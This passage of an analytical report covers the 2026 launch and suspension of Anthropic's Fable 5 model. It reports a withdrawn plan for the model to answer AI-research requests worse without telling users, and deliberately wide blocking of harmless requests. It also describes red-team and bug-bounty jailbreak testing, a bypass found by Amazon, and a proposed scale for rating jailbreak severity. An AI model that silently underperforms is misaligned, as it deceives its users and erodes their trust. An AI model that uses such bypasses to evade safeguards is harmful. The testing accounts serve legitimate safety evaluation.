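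The statements of 22 and 28 May are compatible, because a company can lack strong enough safeguards and still expect to have them soon. The change between 2 and 9 June is harder to explain. In the system card for the new models, published on 9 June, Anthropic reported that an outside tester, Trajectory Labs, had spent five days adapting an earlier jailbreak to the launch version of the safeguards. That version must therefore have existed by about 4 June. By 5 June, participants in a public bug bounty, which pays people for successful attacks, had made about 100,000 attempts against very similar safeguards on Opus 4.8. So on 2 June, Anthropic was probably already testing something close to the safeguards it said it had yet to develop.

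The statement of 2 June could still be literally true if "develop" includes testing. Nobody can know that a safeguard is strong enough until skilled people have tried to break it, and much of that testing happened in the last week before the launch.

Extra staff may explain some of the speed. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company moved people from other teams in the month before launch and doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the problem. That month began around 9 May, so some of the transferred staff may have started before any of the four statements. The transfers make rapid progress more believable and show that Anthropic was prioritizing an early release. But Anthropic did not give the team's size or the dates of the moves, and a larger team explains the optimism of 28 May better than the caution of 2 June.

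Anthropic may also have settled for less precise safeguards than it wanted. On 2 June it described the challenge as making safeguards "both strong and precise enough", where a precise safeguard is one that leaves harmless requests alone. It admitted that the safeguards it launched a week later were not precise. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), published in August, waiting for much better biology safeguards would have delayed general access by "weeks or months". On this reading, the safeguards Anthropic had in mind on 2 June still did not exist on 9 June, and it released the model with cruder ones. This explanation reconciles the statements best, but it is incomplete, because on 2 June Anthropic had said that it lacked robust safeguards as well as precise ones.

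The purpose of each announcement probably also affected its tone. The two cautious statements appeared in posts about Glasswing, which urged organisations to fix their software before models like Mythos became common, while the two confident ones appeared in product launches. Four statements are too few to prove a pattern, but a reader who saw only the Glasswing post of 2 June would not have expected a general release the following week.

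Dianne Na Penn, a head of product at Anthropic, said the company released the model when it did because it was confident in the safeguards (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*). She also said Anthropic had wanted to make the model available "as soon as we could", and acknowledged that the safeguards would block some harmless requests at first.

### How the classifiers and the fallback work

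Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards, and the model is at least as good at hacking as Mythos Preview. Without safeguards, it produced a full working attack in 88.4% of attempts on the Firefox test, compared with 70.8% for Mythos Preview. AISI, which tested early versions, found it about as capable as Mythos Preview. On a new simulated network with basic defences, such as antivirus software on every machine, it reached step 21 of 23 more consistently than any other model, though no model finished. Anthropic now relied on safeguards to prevent the misuse it had prevented in April by withholding Mythos Preview.

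The most important safeguards are the classifiers. For cybersecurity, they work in two stages:

1. A probe screens all traffic. It reads the model's activations, the numbers that the model computes internally as it processes text.
2. If the probe finds something suspicious, a second AI system examines the conversation. This is a language model that Anthropic trained for the task, and its verdict is combined with the probe's to decide whether to block the conversation.

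This presumably saves computing power, because the more compute-intensive check runs on only part of the traffic. Anthropic trained the cyber classifiers on examples of harmful exchanges, on variants that resembled jailbreaks, and on attacks from its own automated testers. It favoured examples of long tasks in which the model works as an agent, because such tasks would make large-scale abuse possible.

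When the classifiers block a request in one of Claude's apps, Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user sees a notice that the model has changed. According to Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, which now also covers a later model, the conversation stays with Opus until the user switches back, and the original request may then trigger the classifiers again. The classifiers also check files, search results and anything else the model reads, so text that somebody else wrote can trigger them. If users turn off automatic switching, the conversation pauses instead and they can edit their message.

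Developers who use the API get no fallback unless they set one up. By default, they receive a refusal that names the category of the problem, so a product built on Fable 5 could stop mid-task if its developer had not prepared for refusals.

At launch, Anthropic announced fallbacks for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation. The cybersecurity classifiers cover writing attacks and other steps of a break-in, such as reconnaissance and moving through a network. They also block dual-use work, for which Anthropic recommended Opus 4.8 with access through the Cyber Verification Program. Security professionals outside Glasswing therefore gained little from Fable 5 in their own field.

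Distillation means training a rival model on Claude's answers. Anthropic said it had found large-scale attempts to distill Claude into competing models in authoritarian countries, and warned that Fable 5's abilities, once copied, could reach the public without safeguards. Blocking distillation also protects Anthropic's business, so the company would have a reason to do it even if the danger were small.

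Customers could not have expected the biology safeguard from the promise of 28 May, which mentioned only cyber safeguards. In April, Anthropic considered the risk from new kinds of biological weapons low. In June it still placed Mythos 5 below its threshold for such weapons, but called this judgement "much less clear" than before.

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked, partly because of an exercise in which six biologists, each paired with an AI expert, had 16 hours to design a way of protecting crops from an engineered disease. Expert graders estimated that the work would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI. Two of the three teams with general microbiologists did better than all three teams with plant disease specialists. The sample was very small, but this result suggested that the model could make up for missing expertise, which is what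 Anthropic's threshold concerns.

### The safety margin

Anthropic deliberately set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless. It calls these blocked requests a safety margin, and made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. With a wide margin, the classifiers miss fewer harmful requests, because a request has to look clearly safe to get through. The margin also reduces the damage from a minor jailbreak, since a user who gets slightly past the classifiers usually reaches only probably harmless material.

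The safeguards also affect harmless users. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* reported that blocked biology questions became a running joke and that some users' sessions stopped mid-task. When Anthropic retrained the biology classifier in August, fallbacks in that field fell by about 85%, although the new version still generally blocked harmful and dual-use research. Most of the biology requests blocked at launch had therefore probably posed little danger. In cybersecurity, the next version of the model had 60% fewer false alarms, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, partly because Anthropic now allowed it to look for software flaws.

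Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* defended the wide margin by arguing that the practical alternative to Fable was Opus, not an unrestricted Mythos. A user whose questions go to Opus 5% of the time is still better off than one who has only Opus. This is a good argument for most customers, who could also keep using Opus 4.8 on the old terms. It offers little to biologists, because the classifiers sent nearly all of their professional questions to Opus, which they already had.

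Anthropic's early data showed a fallback in fewer than 5% of sessions. Fallbacks were concentrated among people who work in the blocked fields. If they had been spread evenly, someone who started 20 sessions a week would have seen at most about one a week. The 5% figure includes both correct blocks and false alarms, so it doesn't measure how often the classifiers were wrong.

### Thirty days of data retention

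Anthropic also began requiring that all prompts to and answers from Mythos-class models be kept for 30 days, including when customers use the models through another company's cloud service. The stored data helps Anthropic detect misuse that is visible only across many requests. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives state-sponsored espionage and data extortion as examples. The data also helps Anthropic find new jailbreaks and reduce false alarms.

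Anthropic said it would not train new models on this data. By default, only automated systems examine it. A small group of approved reviewers can read a conversation in limited cases, such as when those systems flag it. Each access is recorded in a log that the reviewers cannot alter. Anthropic automatically deletes the data after 30 days unless the systems have flagged it or the law requires Anthropic to keep it.

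The rule changed nothing for people on consumer plans, because Anthropic already stored their conversations. It affected businesses with zero data retention agreements, under which Anthropic stored nothing. They had to give up that protection wherever they used Fable 5, or stay with older models. The Verge reported, according to Reuters, that Microsoft, one of the original Glasswing partners, was limiting its employees' use of Fable 5 while its lawyers studied the rule. Anthropic later let some eligible customers use the model without retention for a limited time, according to its *Covered Models*.

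### How the safeguards did in testing

In the launch announcement, Anthropic reported that bug bounty testers had found no universal jailbreak (a technique that works across a whole class of harmful requests) in more than 1,000 hours of testing. Anthropic had also asked outside organisations to attack the safeguards and had run its own automated attacks.

| Tester | Model attacked | Effort | Result |
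|---|---|---|---|
| Public bug bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts | No universal jailbreak, two that each worked on one task |
| Private bug bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreak |
| AISI | Fable 5 | A few hours, then about two days | Progress towards a universal jailbreak |
| Trajectory Labs | Mostly Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About five days on each of two approaches | Jailbreaks for individual tasks, none universal |
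| 10a Labs | Mostly Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 20 hours | No jailbreak |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per run | 5% of tasks completed |

The bug bounty is weaker evidence than it appears from the 1,000-hour figure. Anthropic estimated the hours from the number of attempts in the public contest, which works out to about 36 seconds per attempt. All of those attempts were against Opus 4.8, which had the same second-stage classifier as Fable 5 but a different probe, because a probe must be trained for each model. Only the 2,000 private submissions, about 2% of the total, were against Fable 5. Participants also had no API access, so they could not automate attacks on a large scale the way a well-equipped criminal group might.

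AISI's results are more worrying. Within a few hours, its testers found a jailbreak that got Fable 5 to answer single questions about offensive hacking. After about two more days, they could sometimes get it through several steps of a malicious task, but could not reliably get it to complete a long one. AISI warned against using these times to compare Fable 5 with other models, because it had little time and had to adapt its methods. It was still testing the model when Anthropic released it.

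Another outside partner, which Anthropic did not name, found that Fable 5 complied with none of its harmful single requests, even when the partner tried 30 publicly known jailbreaks. AISI's success with single questions shows that safeguards that stop well-known methods may still fail against experts who develop new ones.

Anthropic wrote that it expected the classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts. AISI had tested the launch version for only two or three days when it reported its results, and was still making progress. The tests were therefore too short to show whether the safeguards met Anthropic's standard.

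Anthropic's tests show a large improvement over earlier models. Its automated attacker completed 57% of its tasks on Opus 4.8 with that model's normal safeguards, compared with 5% on Fable 5. Many of these tasks were simple, and Anthropic said it had not yet seen a successful jailbreak on more realistic ones. When nobody tried to evade the classifiers, they flagged 407 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, after 27 turns on average.

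Anthropic said that preventing every universal jailbreak was probably impossible, and that it aimed to make the remaining ones slow and costly enough that it could detect them before anyone could use them widely. By that standard, the decision to release Fable 5 was defensible. Mowshowitz similarly judged the situation "probably fine" in practice but still somewhat frightening. An extra week or two of testing would have given AISI time to finish its attack and still let Anthropic keep its promise of access within weeks.

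### The undisclosed limits on AI research

Anthropic originally gave Fable 5 another safeguard for requests about developing advanced language models, such as designing specialised chips or building the systems that train a model across many computers. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quoted the relevant passage from the 319-page system card, which Anthropic has since rewritten. Fable 5 would answer these requests less well than it could, without telling the user, instead of handing them to Opus 4.8. Anthropic listed several ways of doing this, including changing the prompt, adjusting the model's internal activations and retraining a small part of it.

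Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. It said it was worried about helping other developers build dangerous systems without comparable safeguards. Its terms of service already prohibited customers from using Claude to build competing models, but it expected some to do so anyway.

Researchers and policy experts objected within hours. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology policy, said the "secret sabotage" strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). Jeremy Howard, head of the research group Fast AI, pointed out that Anthropic would still use its best model for its own AI research. He argued that the limits would not stop the technology from advancing and would only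 increase Anthropic's power over others.

Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, wrote in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* that he could no longer trust the best available model in his own field. He accepted the cybersecurity and biology safeguards because they were visible, and asked why Anthropic had not also used a visible classifier for AI research.

Anthropic answered that question when it reversed the policy, within two days of the launch. Willison (2026) reproduced its explanation in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. Anthropic said that a visible safeguard takes time to build because it has to be robust against people probing it to find out what triggers it. A hidden safeguard could be ready sooner and targeted more narrowly, with very few false alarms. Anthropic called its choice of a hidden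 safeguard "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. Flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, as in the other fields.

Mowshowitz thought the original reasoning was sound but ignored the damage to trust. A hidden limit also affects everyone who suspects it has been used on them, and any odd answer about machine learning would raise that suspicion. He argued that a visible fallback would do less harm even if it triggered ten times as often. He praised the quick reversal, while Lambert said it addressed a key concern but did not fully restore trust. Willison wanted Anthropic to drop this category of restriction altogether.

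The explanation is also the clearest evidence that Anthropic's wish to release Fable 5 quickly affected the design of the model's safeguards. The company chose hidden limits to save time, then began replacing them within days once people complained. Visible limits were evidently feasible with a short delay, though Anthropic warned that they might flag more harmless requests.

### What "all our customers" received

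The kind of access depended on how a customer paid.

| Customers | Access announced on 9 June |
|---|---|
| API users and businesses that pay by use | Fable 5, with no end date |
| Subscribers on Pro, Max, Team and seat-based Enterprise plans | Fable 5 at no extra cost until 22 June, then only with usage credits |
| Users of the free plan | None listed |
| Organisations that already had Mythos Preview | Fable 5, and Mythos 5 without the cyber safeguards |
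| Selected biology researchers | A version without the biology and chemistry safeguards, planned for the coming weeks |

Fable 5 cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, twice the price of Opus 4.8 but 60% less than Mythos Preview. In Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, Penn said that the model's better performance could mean a lower overall cost per task. Fable 5 would then have to finish a task with less than half the tokens that Opus 4.8 needed, or succeed where Opus 4.8 would need several attempts. This is plausible for long and difficult work. The payments company Stripe reported that in one day Fable 5 had made a change across 50 million lines of code that would have taken a team more than two months by hand. For routine work, Opus 4.8 was probably cheaper.

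Anthropic planned to include Fable 5 in subscriptions for only 14 days. It expected demand to be high and hard to predict, and said it would restore the model as a standard part of subscriptions once it had enough computing capacity. Outsiders had suspected a capacity shortage in April, and Anthropic now gave capacity as the reason for limiting subscribers' access.

Ordinary customers still could not use Mythos 5. Anthropic planned a program through which security organisations could apply for it, but Penn told Axios that there was no clear timeline. In November, Anthropic still listed Mythos 5 as available only to approved partners.

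This did not break the promise as Anthropic had worded it. On 28 May, Anthropic said that Mythos-class models needed stronger cyber safeguards before a general release, so customers had no reason to expect unrestricted hacking ability. Some press coverage was less careful. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Plans Wide Release of Mythos-Level AI Models in Weeks* (2026) described the coming models as comparable to Mythos in cybersecurity capabilities. Fable 5 had these capabilities, but its classifiers were meant to stop customers from using them.

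Most paying customers got what Anthropic had promised. Anthropic said Fable 5 performed effectively as well as Mythos 5 in sessions without a fallback, which made up more than 95% of the total. Mollick, who had criticised Opus 4.7, found Fable 5 considerably better than nearly every other public model he had used. Anthropic only partly kept the promise for subscribers, who had no assurance of included access after 22 June, and for businesses that could not accept data retention. Biologists could hardly use the model for their work, even though they could buy it.

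Even this access lasted only three days at first. On 12 June, Anthropic suspended both models for all customers after the US government imposed export controls on them.

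## The US export-control order and the suspension of Fable 5

On 2 June, ten days before the US government restricted Fable 5, President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It gave several agencies 60 days to work with AI developers to design a voluntary framework for testing models like Fable 5. Developers who took part would give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before offering them to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would use classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models the framework covered.

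The executive order states that it does not authorise a mandatory licence for releasing AI models. But the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) pointed out that this passage does not address export controls, which Commerce used against Anthropic.

The agencies had until 1 August to set up the framework, so Anthropic could not have followed it when releasing Fable 5 on 9 June. But Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026) reported that officials had told Anthropic they would treat the release as the first test of the executive order.

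Accounts differ on whether the government agreed to the release. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) cites a person close to Anthropic who said the company had tested Fable 5 with the government and received its approval. Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) cites an administration official who said the government had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. Axios did not report when the government tried. If the official meant the calls on 12 June, both accounts could be true.

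### The Amazon report and the shutdown

Within two days of the launch, Amazon researchers found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards, and Amazon told Anthropic. Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors and was one of the original Glasswing partners.

*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reconstructs how the finding reached the government. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who was leading the administration's response to Mythos. Jassy did so the same day, but added that the hacking abilities of every company's leading models worried him.

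The next day, officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the problem or withdraw the model. At 5:21 pm Eastern Time, the company received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before providing either model to any destination abroad or any "foreign person" anywhere, according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

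Americans could legally have kept using the models, but the order took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. That evening, Willison (2026) ran a script that sent Fable 5 a short message every minute. The model last responded just before 9:58 pm, and a minute later the script received an error message that recommended Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 and Anthropic's other models remained available.

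### How an export control can apply inside the United States

An export control requires a company to get a government licence before sending certain goods, software or technical information abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, administers the rules that Lutnick used.

These rules can also apply within the United States. If a company in California gives controlled source code to an engineer who is neither a US citizen nor a permanent resident, the law treats this as an export to the engineer's home country (a "deemed export"). Lutnick's letter therefore covered foreign users in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees.

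BIS can impose such a requirement on a single company through an "is informed" letter, which takes effect immediately and needs no public consultation. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, noted that BIS had used these letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. It had never used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

The main legal question is whether using a model through the internet counts as an export. The weights stay on Anthropic's servers, and the user only sends and receives text. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that BIS has treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules, and that under a 2016 rule, potential access to a technology alone does not count as releasing it.

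The deemed-export rule leaves out compiled software, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. Access to a model seems to deserve the same treatment, even though Commerce could argue that such access amounts to a transfer because distillation lets foreign companies copy the model's abilities from its answers.

Lutnick's choice of legal provisions was also odd. One concerns military-intelligence users from listed countries, including Russia and China, but the letter covered people from every country. The other allows temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and an expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used it before.

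Before the letter became public, Rozenshtein considered the order's legal basis plausible but far from clear for remote use. The House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many lawmakers thought existing law did not cover it. After reading the letter, Harvard Law Review called its legal basis "novel and uncertain". A legal technology company sued over the order on 23 June.

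The control was easier to justify for Anthropic's foreign employees who worked directly with the weights, but Anthropic may have needed some of them to repair the safeguards.

### The government's case

Lutnick wrote that the models could end up in the hands of military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern. That fear is reasonable for a model that AISI had found to be roughly as capable at hacking as Mythos Preview. If a foreign service could reliably get past Fable 5's safeguards, it would have those abilities for the price of an ordinary account.

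David Sacks, a Trump adviser and formerly the White House's lead official on AI, gave the fullest public defence of the order. According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*, Sacks said that the administration had asked Amodei to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and had acted "reluctantly" after Amodei refused. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that officials gave no details in the first call, only the 90-minute deadline, and that the company never refused to fix anything. Both sides may be describing the same conversation, since a company that asks for evidence before withdrawing a product can appear to be refusing.

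Another official gave Axios a different reason, saying that the models had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security, perhaps within weeks. A better classifier would not have met that condition, so Anthropic could not be sure which problem it had to solve.

The relationship was already poor. In February, the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Herrera and Nolan also cite a Washington Post report on Glasswing, which said the administration had approved 111 organisations for access to Mythos and Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of links to China. Anthropic quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government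 asked, a source close to Anthropic said.

In July, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks, as S&P Global (2026) reported. When members asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, Kessler referred them to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body. Other departments had not reviewed the letter, and Kessler said the law did not require them to.

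### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same evening, described the finding as a narrow jailbreak that revealed a few minor, already known flaws. Anthropic said it had told customers to expect such jailbreaks. It argued that if the government recalled every model with such a weakness, no leading company could release anything.

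Anthropic's strongest evidence, reported on 30 June, was that three weaker models (Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7) could all find the flaws described in Amazon's report. Fable 5 had also written code demonstrating how to exploit one flaw. Every model Anthropic tested could produce the same demonstration, including Haiku 4.5, its cheapest. An attacker would therefore have gained nothing from these particular results.

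This comparison does not settle how dangerous the technique was. Amazon's researchers tried it on a few flaws, and Fable 5 might have succeeded on harder ones where weaker models failed. Anthropic said the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos-class models, but it ran those tests itself and had an interest in the result.

Anthropic had also not mentioned the exploit demonstration in its first statement. It later put exploit development in a category that Fable 5's classifiers should generally block. The demonstration may have been harmless, but it was arguably closer to what the safeguards were meant to block than Anthropic's first description suggested.

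Outside experts mostly supported the company. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, had seen Amazon's findings and said they involved prompts for defensive work, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter asking the administration to reverse the order. Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief who organised the letter, said the findings did not appear unique to Anthropic's models. Some of the expert support was not independent, because Anthropic had brought in a well-known bug hunter to help assess the report.

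Fox Business reported that Amazon and five other companies had found a way to unlock the stronger model's full hacking abilities, but no public evidence supports this, and it does not fit either Moussouris' or Anthropic's description. If the report were right, comparing a few known flaws would not address the main concern.

### From the impasse to the return of Fable 5

Senior Anthropic engineers travelled to Washington within two days, but the first round of talks ended on 16 June without agreement. On 18 June, two Democratic and two Republican members of the House wrote to Lutnick to ask whether other public models had the same abilities, whether Commerce had tested them by the same standard, and what Anthropic had to do to get the controls lifted. Rep. Liccardo's office published the letter as *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026).

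On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to more than 100 US companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Foreign employees of these organizations and of Anthropic could use it too. Fable 5 remained restricted, so the model with fewer safeguards came back first, which makes sense if the government was most worried about who could use the models. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that Lutnick kept the right to change the list of approved organizations at any time.

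Four days later, Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), citing Reuters, reported that Anthropic had agreed to look actively for security risks, work with the government on procedures for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick warned that Commerce could reimpose the controls if Anthropic did not keep its commitments.

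Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on its own platforms on 1 July, 19 days after the suspension. Customers of the large cloud services got it back soon afterwards. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to offer Mythos 5 abroad, but it said it was still coordinating with the government on access for other Glasswing partners.

Because of the suspension, subscribers lost the last ten days of the two weeks of included access to Fable 5 that Anthropic had planned. When the model returned, they could use it for up to half of their weekly limits until 7 July, a deadline Anthropic later extended to 12 July.

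### The added classifier

Before Fable 5 returned, Anthropic trained a new safety classifier to detect the behaviour described in Amazon's report. Anthropic said the classifier blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, and that the remaining cases might yield information too vague to help an attacker. This figure covers only one technique, so it does not show how well Fable 5 would resist others.

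The new classifier also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Within days, some users complained that Fable 5 handled coding tasks less freely than at its launch, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*.

If Anthropic's comparison was correct, the change made little difference to security. Flagged requests still went to Opus 4.8, which could find the same flaws, although that model's own safeguards would stop some of the work. The main benefit of the change was that it resolved the government's complaint, but it also interrupted programmers more often.

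Anthropic reported that CAISI had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Kessler referred Congress to CAISI for the government's assessment of the risk. CAISI's view, as Anthropic relayed it, is hard to reconcile with the claim that the original safeguards were so weak that the models had to be taken down within hours. Strong safeguards may still be too weak for a very capable model, but the government has not publicly made that argument in any detail.

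### A scale for the severity of jailbreaks

The dispute lasted as long as it did partly because the two sides had no common way to judge a jailbreak. Anthropic proposed four measures, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners.

| Measure | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | The jailbreak greatly speeds up even experts |
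| Breadth | It works on one narrow target | It works for many kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | An attacker needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes specialist knowledge | It is already widely known |

In a fuller draft, Anthropic added up the four scores to rate a jailbreak from 0 to 4, with each level several times as serious as the one below. Reviewers can raise the rating if they think the formula understates the danger, but they cannot lower it.

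If a jailbreak scores zero for capability gain, scoring stops and the jailbreak ranks as informational. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model discover Log4Shell before anyone else could find it would have been serious. Today the same result would score zero, because every scanner detects the flaw.

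By Anthropic's account of the Amazon report, that jailbreak would probably score zero too, no matter how easily other people could repeat it. The rule is sensible, but it favours Anthropic's side of the argument. Its results depend heavily on who decides what weaker models can do, and on whether the reviewers test the technique beyond the examples in the original report.

CNAS, a Washington think tank, published a similar proposal, *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), four days before Anthropic's. It also considers how broad a jailbreak is, how dangerous the material it unlocks is and how easily it can spread. Its fourth measure is whether the jailbreak works only for single questions or also for long tasks that a model carries out on its own. This addition is useful because the most worrying misuse of Fable 5 would involve long tasks. CNAS also wanted government agencies to reproduce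 and rate each jailbreak, which would avoid leaving developers to judge their own products.

Anthropic also opened a channel for reporting cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* praised the channel for letting researchers publish their findings and tell other affected companies, but noted that Anthropic does not pay for reports and accepts only those about cybersecurity.

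### Government testing before release

Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security. Government testers would get both the model and its safeguards before a broad release, along with substantial computing power and help from Anthropic's staff. Anthropic would also tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks and send them new safeguards to test.

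This promise goes further than the executive order, which mentions access to models but not to their safeguards. The difference matters because the government's complaint about Fable 5 concerned its safeguards. However, Anthropic did not say how long the access would last, while the executive order allows up to 30 days. Anthropic also did not say what would happen if the testers objected.

Anthropic agreed to join the clearinghouse the executive order had called for, where government and industry would coordinate searching for software flaws and distributing patches.

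These arrangements are legally voluntary, but companies now have a strong reason to take part. Kessler told Congress that developers knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit models whose makers did not follow the path in the executive order. On the day Lutnick partly reopened access to Mythos 5, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a short list of government-approved partners. Sam Altman said publicly that this was not quite the best process.

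### Whether the release was premature or the order disproportionate

The case that Anthropic released Fable 5 too early is that AISI was still making progress towards a universal jailbreak when the model went on sale, and that Amazon found its bypass within two days. Anthropic could have first given Amazon and other Glasswing partners a week or two to test the finished safeguards, and they would have privately reported any bypass they found.

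Waiting would also have done little harm. Even a first release on 1 July would have kept the promise of access within weeks, and customers would not have lost a model they had started to build on.

But more testing would not have removed every narrow jailbreak. CNAS argues that all such models are vulnerable in principle, and Anthropic had designed its monitoring expecting some attacks to succeed. The Amazon report is therefore weaker evidence of a premature release than AISI's unfinished test, which concerned a much broader failure.

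The evidence that the order was disproportionate is stronger. In April, AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 within six hours, according to CNAS, and the government imposed no export controls on that model. The order also covered Mythos 5, which had no cyber safeguards to bypass, so a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards was no reason to take Mythos 5 away from vetted organisations using it for defence. The concern about partners with links to China might have justified removing those partners.

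In the government's defence, officials could not know on 12 June how serious the finding was, and a short suspension does less damage than a major cyberattack. Those reasons could justify a pause of a few days while CAISI repeated Anthropic's comparison with other models, but they do not explain a 90-minute deadline, or why Fable 5 stayed offline for more than two weeks after Anthropic had identified a public model with the same abilities.

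Anthropic still took an avoidable risk by launching before it had agreed with the government on what would count as a serious failure. It released the model intending to watch for jailbreaks and fix them, which works only if the authorities tolerate minor ones in the meantime. It published its severity scale and its offer of expanded testing only after the suspension, though it could have proposed both before 9 June. Proposing them earlier might not have been enough, because the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out, according to the Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan cite.

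## Release pace and Mythos-class access from July to December 2026

Anthropic released Opus 5 on 24 July 2026, 57 days after Opus 4.8, and Opus 5.5 on 22 September, 60 days later. Neither gap matched the earlier 42-day interval, and by 9 November another 48 days had passed without a new Opus. Counting all its models, however, Anthropic launched much more often than before.

The dates in the table come from Anthropic's log of changes to its apps and from its *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), which cover its developer services.

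| Model | Release date (2026) | Days since last model in the same tier | Days since last launch in any tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 9 June | – | 12 |
| Sonnet 5 | 30 June | 133 | 21 |
| Opus 5 | 24 July | 57 | 24 |
| Fable 5.1 | 1 September | 84 | 39 |
| Opus 5.5 | 22 September | 60 | 21 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 28 September | 90 | 6 |
| Haiku 5.5 | 7 October | 357 | 9 |
| Fable 5.2 | 9 November | 69 | 33 |

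Mythos 5.1 and 5.2, the versions for vetted users, came out on the same days as the matching Fable models.

9to5Mac's *Anthropic upgrades Claude with new Opus 5 model, details here* reported that the wait of about two months for Opus 5 matched Anthropic's earlier cadence. It matched only the average, since the two previous intervals were 70 and 42 days. The intervals after Opus 4.8 were about two weeks shorter than the old ten-week norm, so Opus releases sped up, but by less than the May launch had suggested.

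### Why counting only Opus is misleading

Anthropic launched eight models after Opus 4 in the 371 days up to the release of Opus 4.8, or about one every seven weeks. It launched the next eight in 165 days, or about one every three weeks. Three of these were Fable models, from a tier that ordinary customers could not buy before June. Excluding them, Anthropic still launched a model about every five weeks.

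Until June, each new Opus was also the best model that Anthropic sold to everyone. After that, the best model could come from either the Opus or the Fable tier. Anthropic released an Opus or Fable model every 33 days on average between 28 May and 9 November, and the longest gap was 48 days.

That combined count can also mislead, because not every launch improved on the best model already on sale. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* described the model as close to Fable 5 at half the price. On a programming test run by Cursor, Opus 5 scored 70% at $8.23 per task and Fable 5 scored 70.5% at $17.32, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. Customers who wanted the strongest model regardless of price had no reason to switch in July. For them, the relevant intervals are the 84 and 69 days between Fable models, which are close to the old wait for a new Opus.

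Opus 5.5 came out three weeks after Fable 5.1 and beat it on many tests, even though it belonged to the lower tier and cost 60% less per token. The scores below are from Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2*. The last row instead gives the scores of Mythos 5.1 and 5.2, which don't have Fable's cyber safeguards.

| Test | What it measures | Fable 5.1 | Opus 5.5 | Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
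| FrontierSWE v2 | Software engineering | 56.3% | 62.3% | 69.9% |
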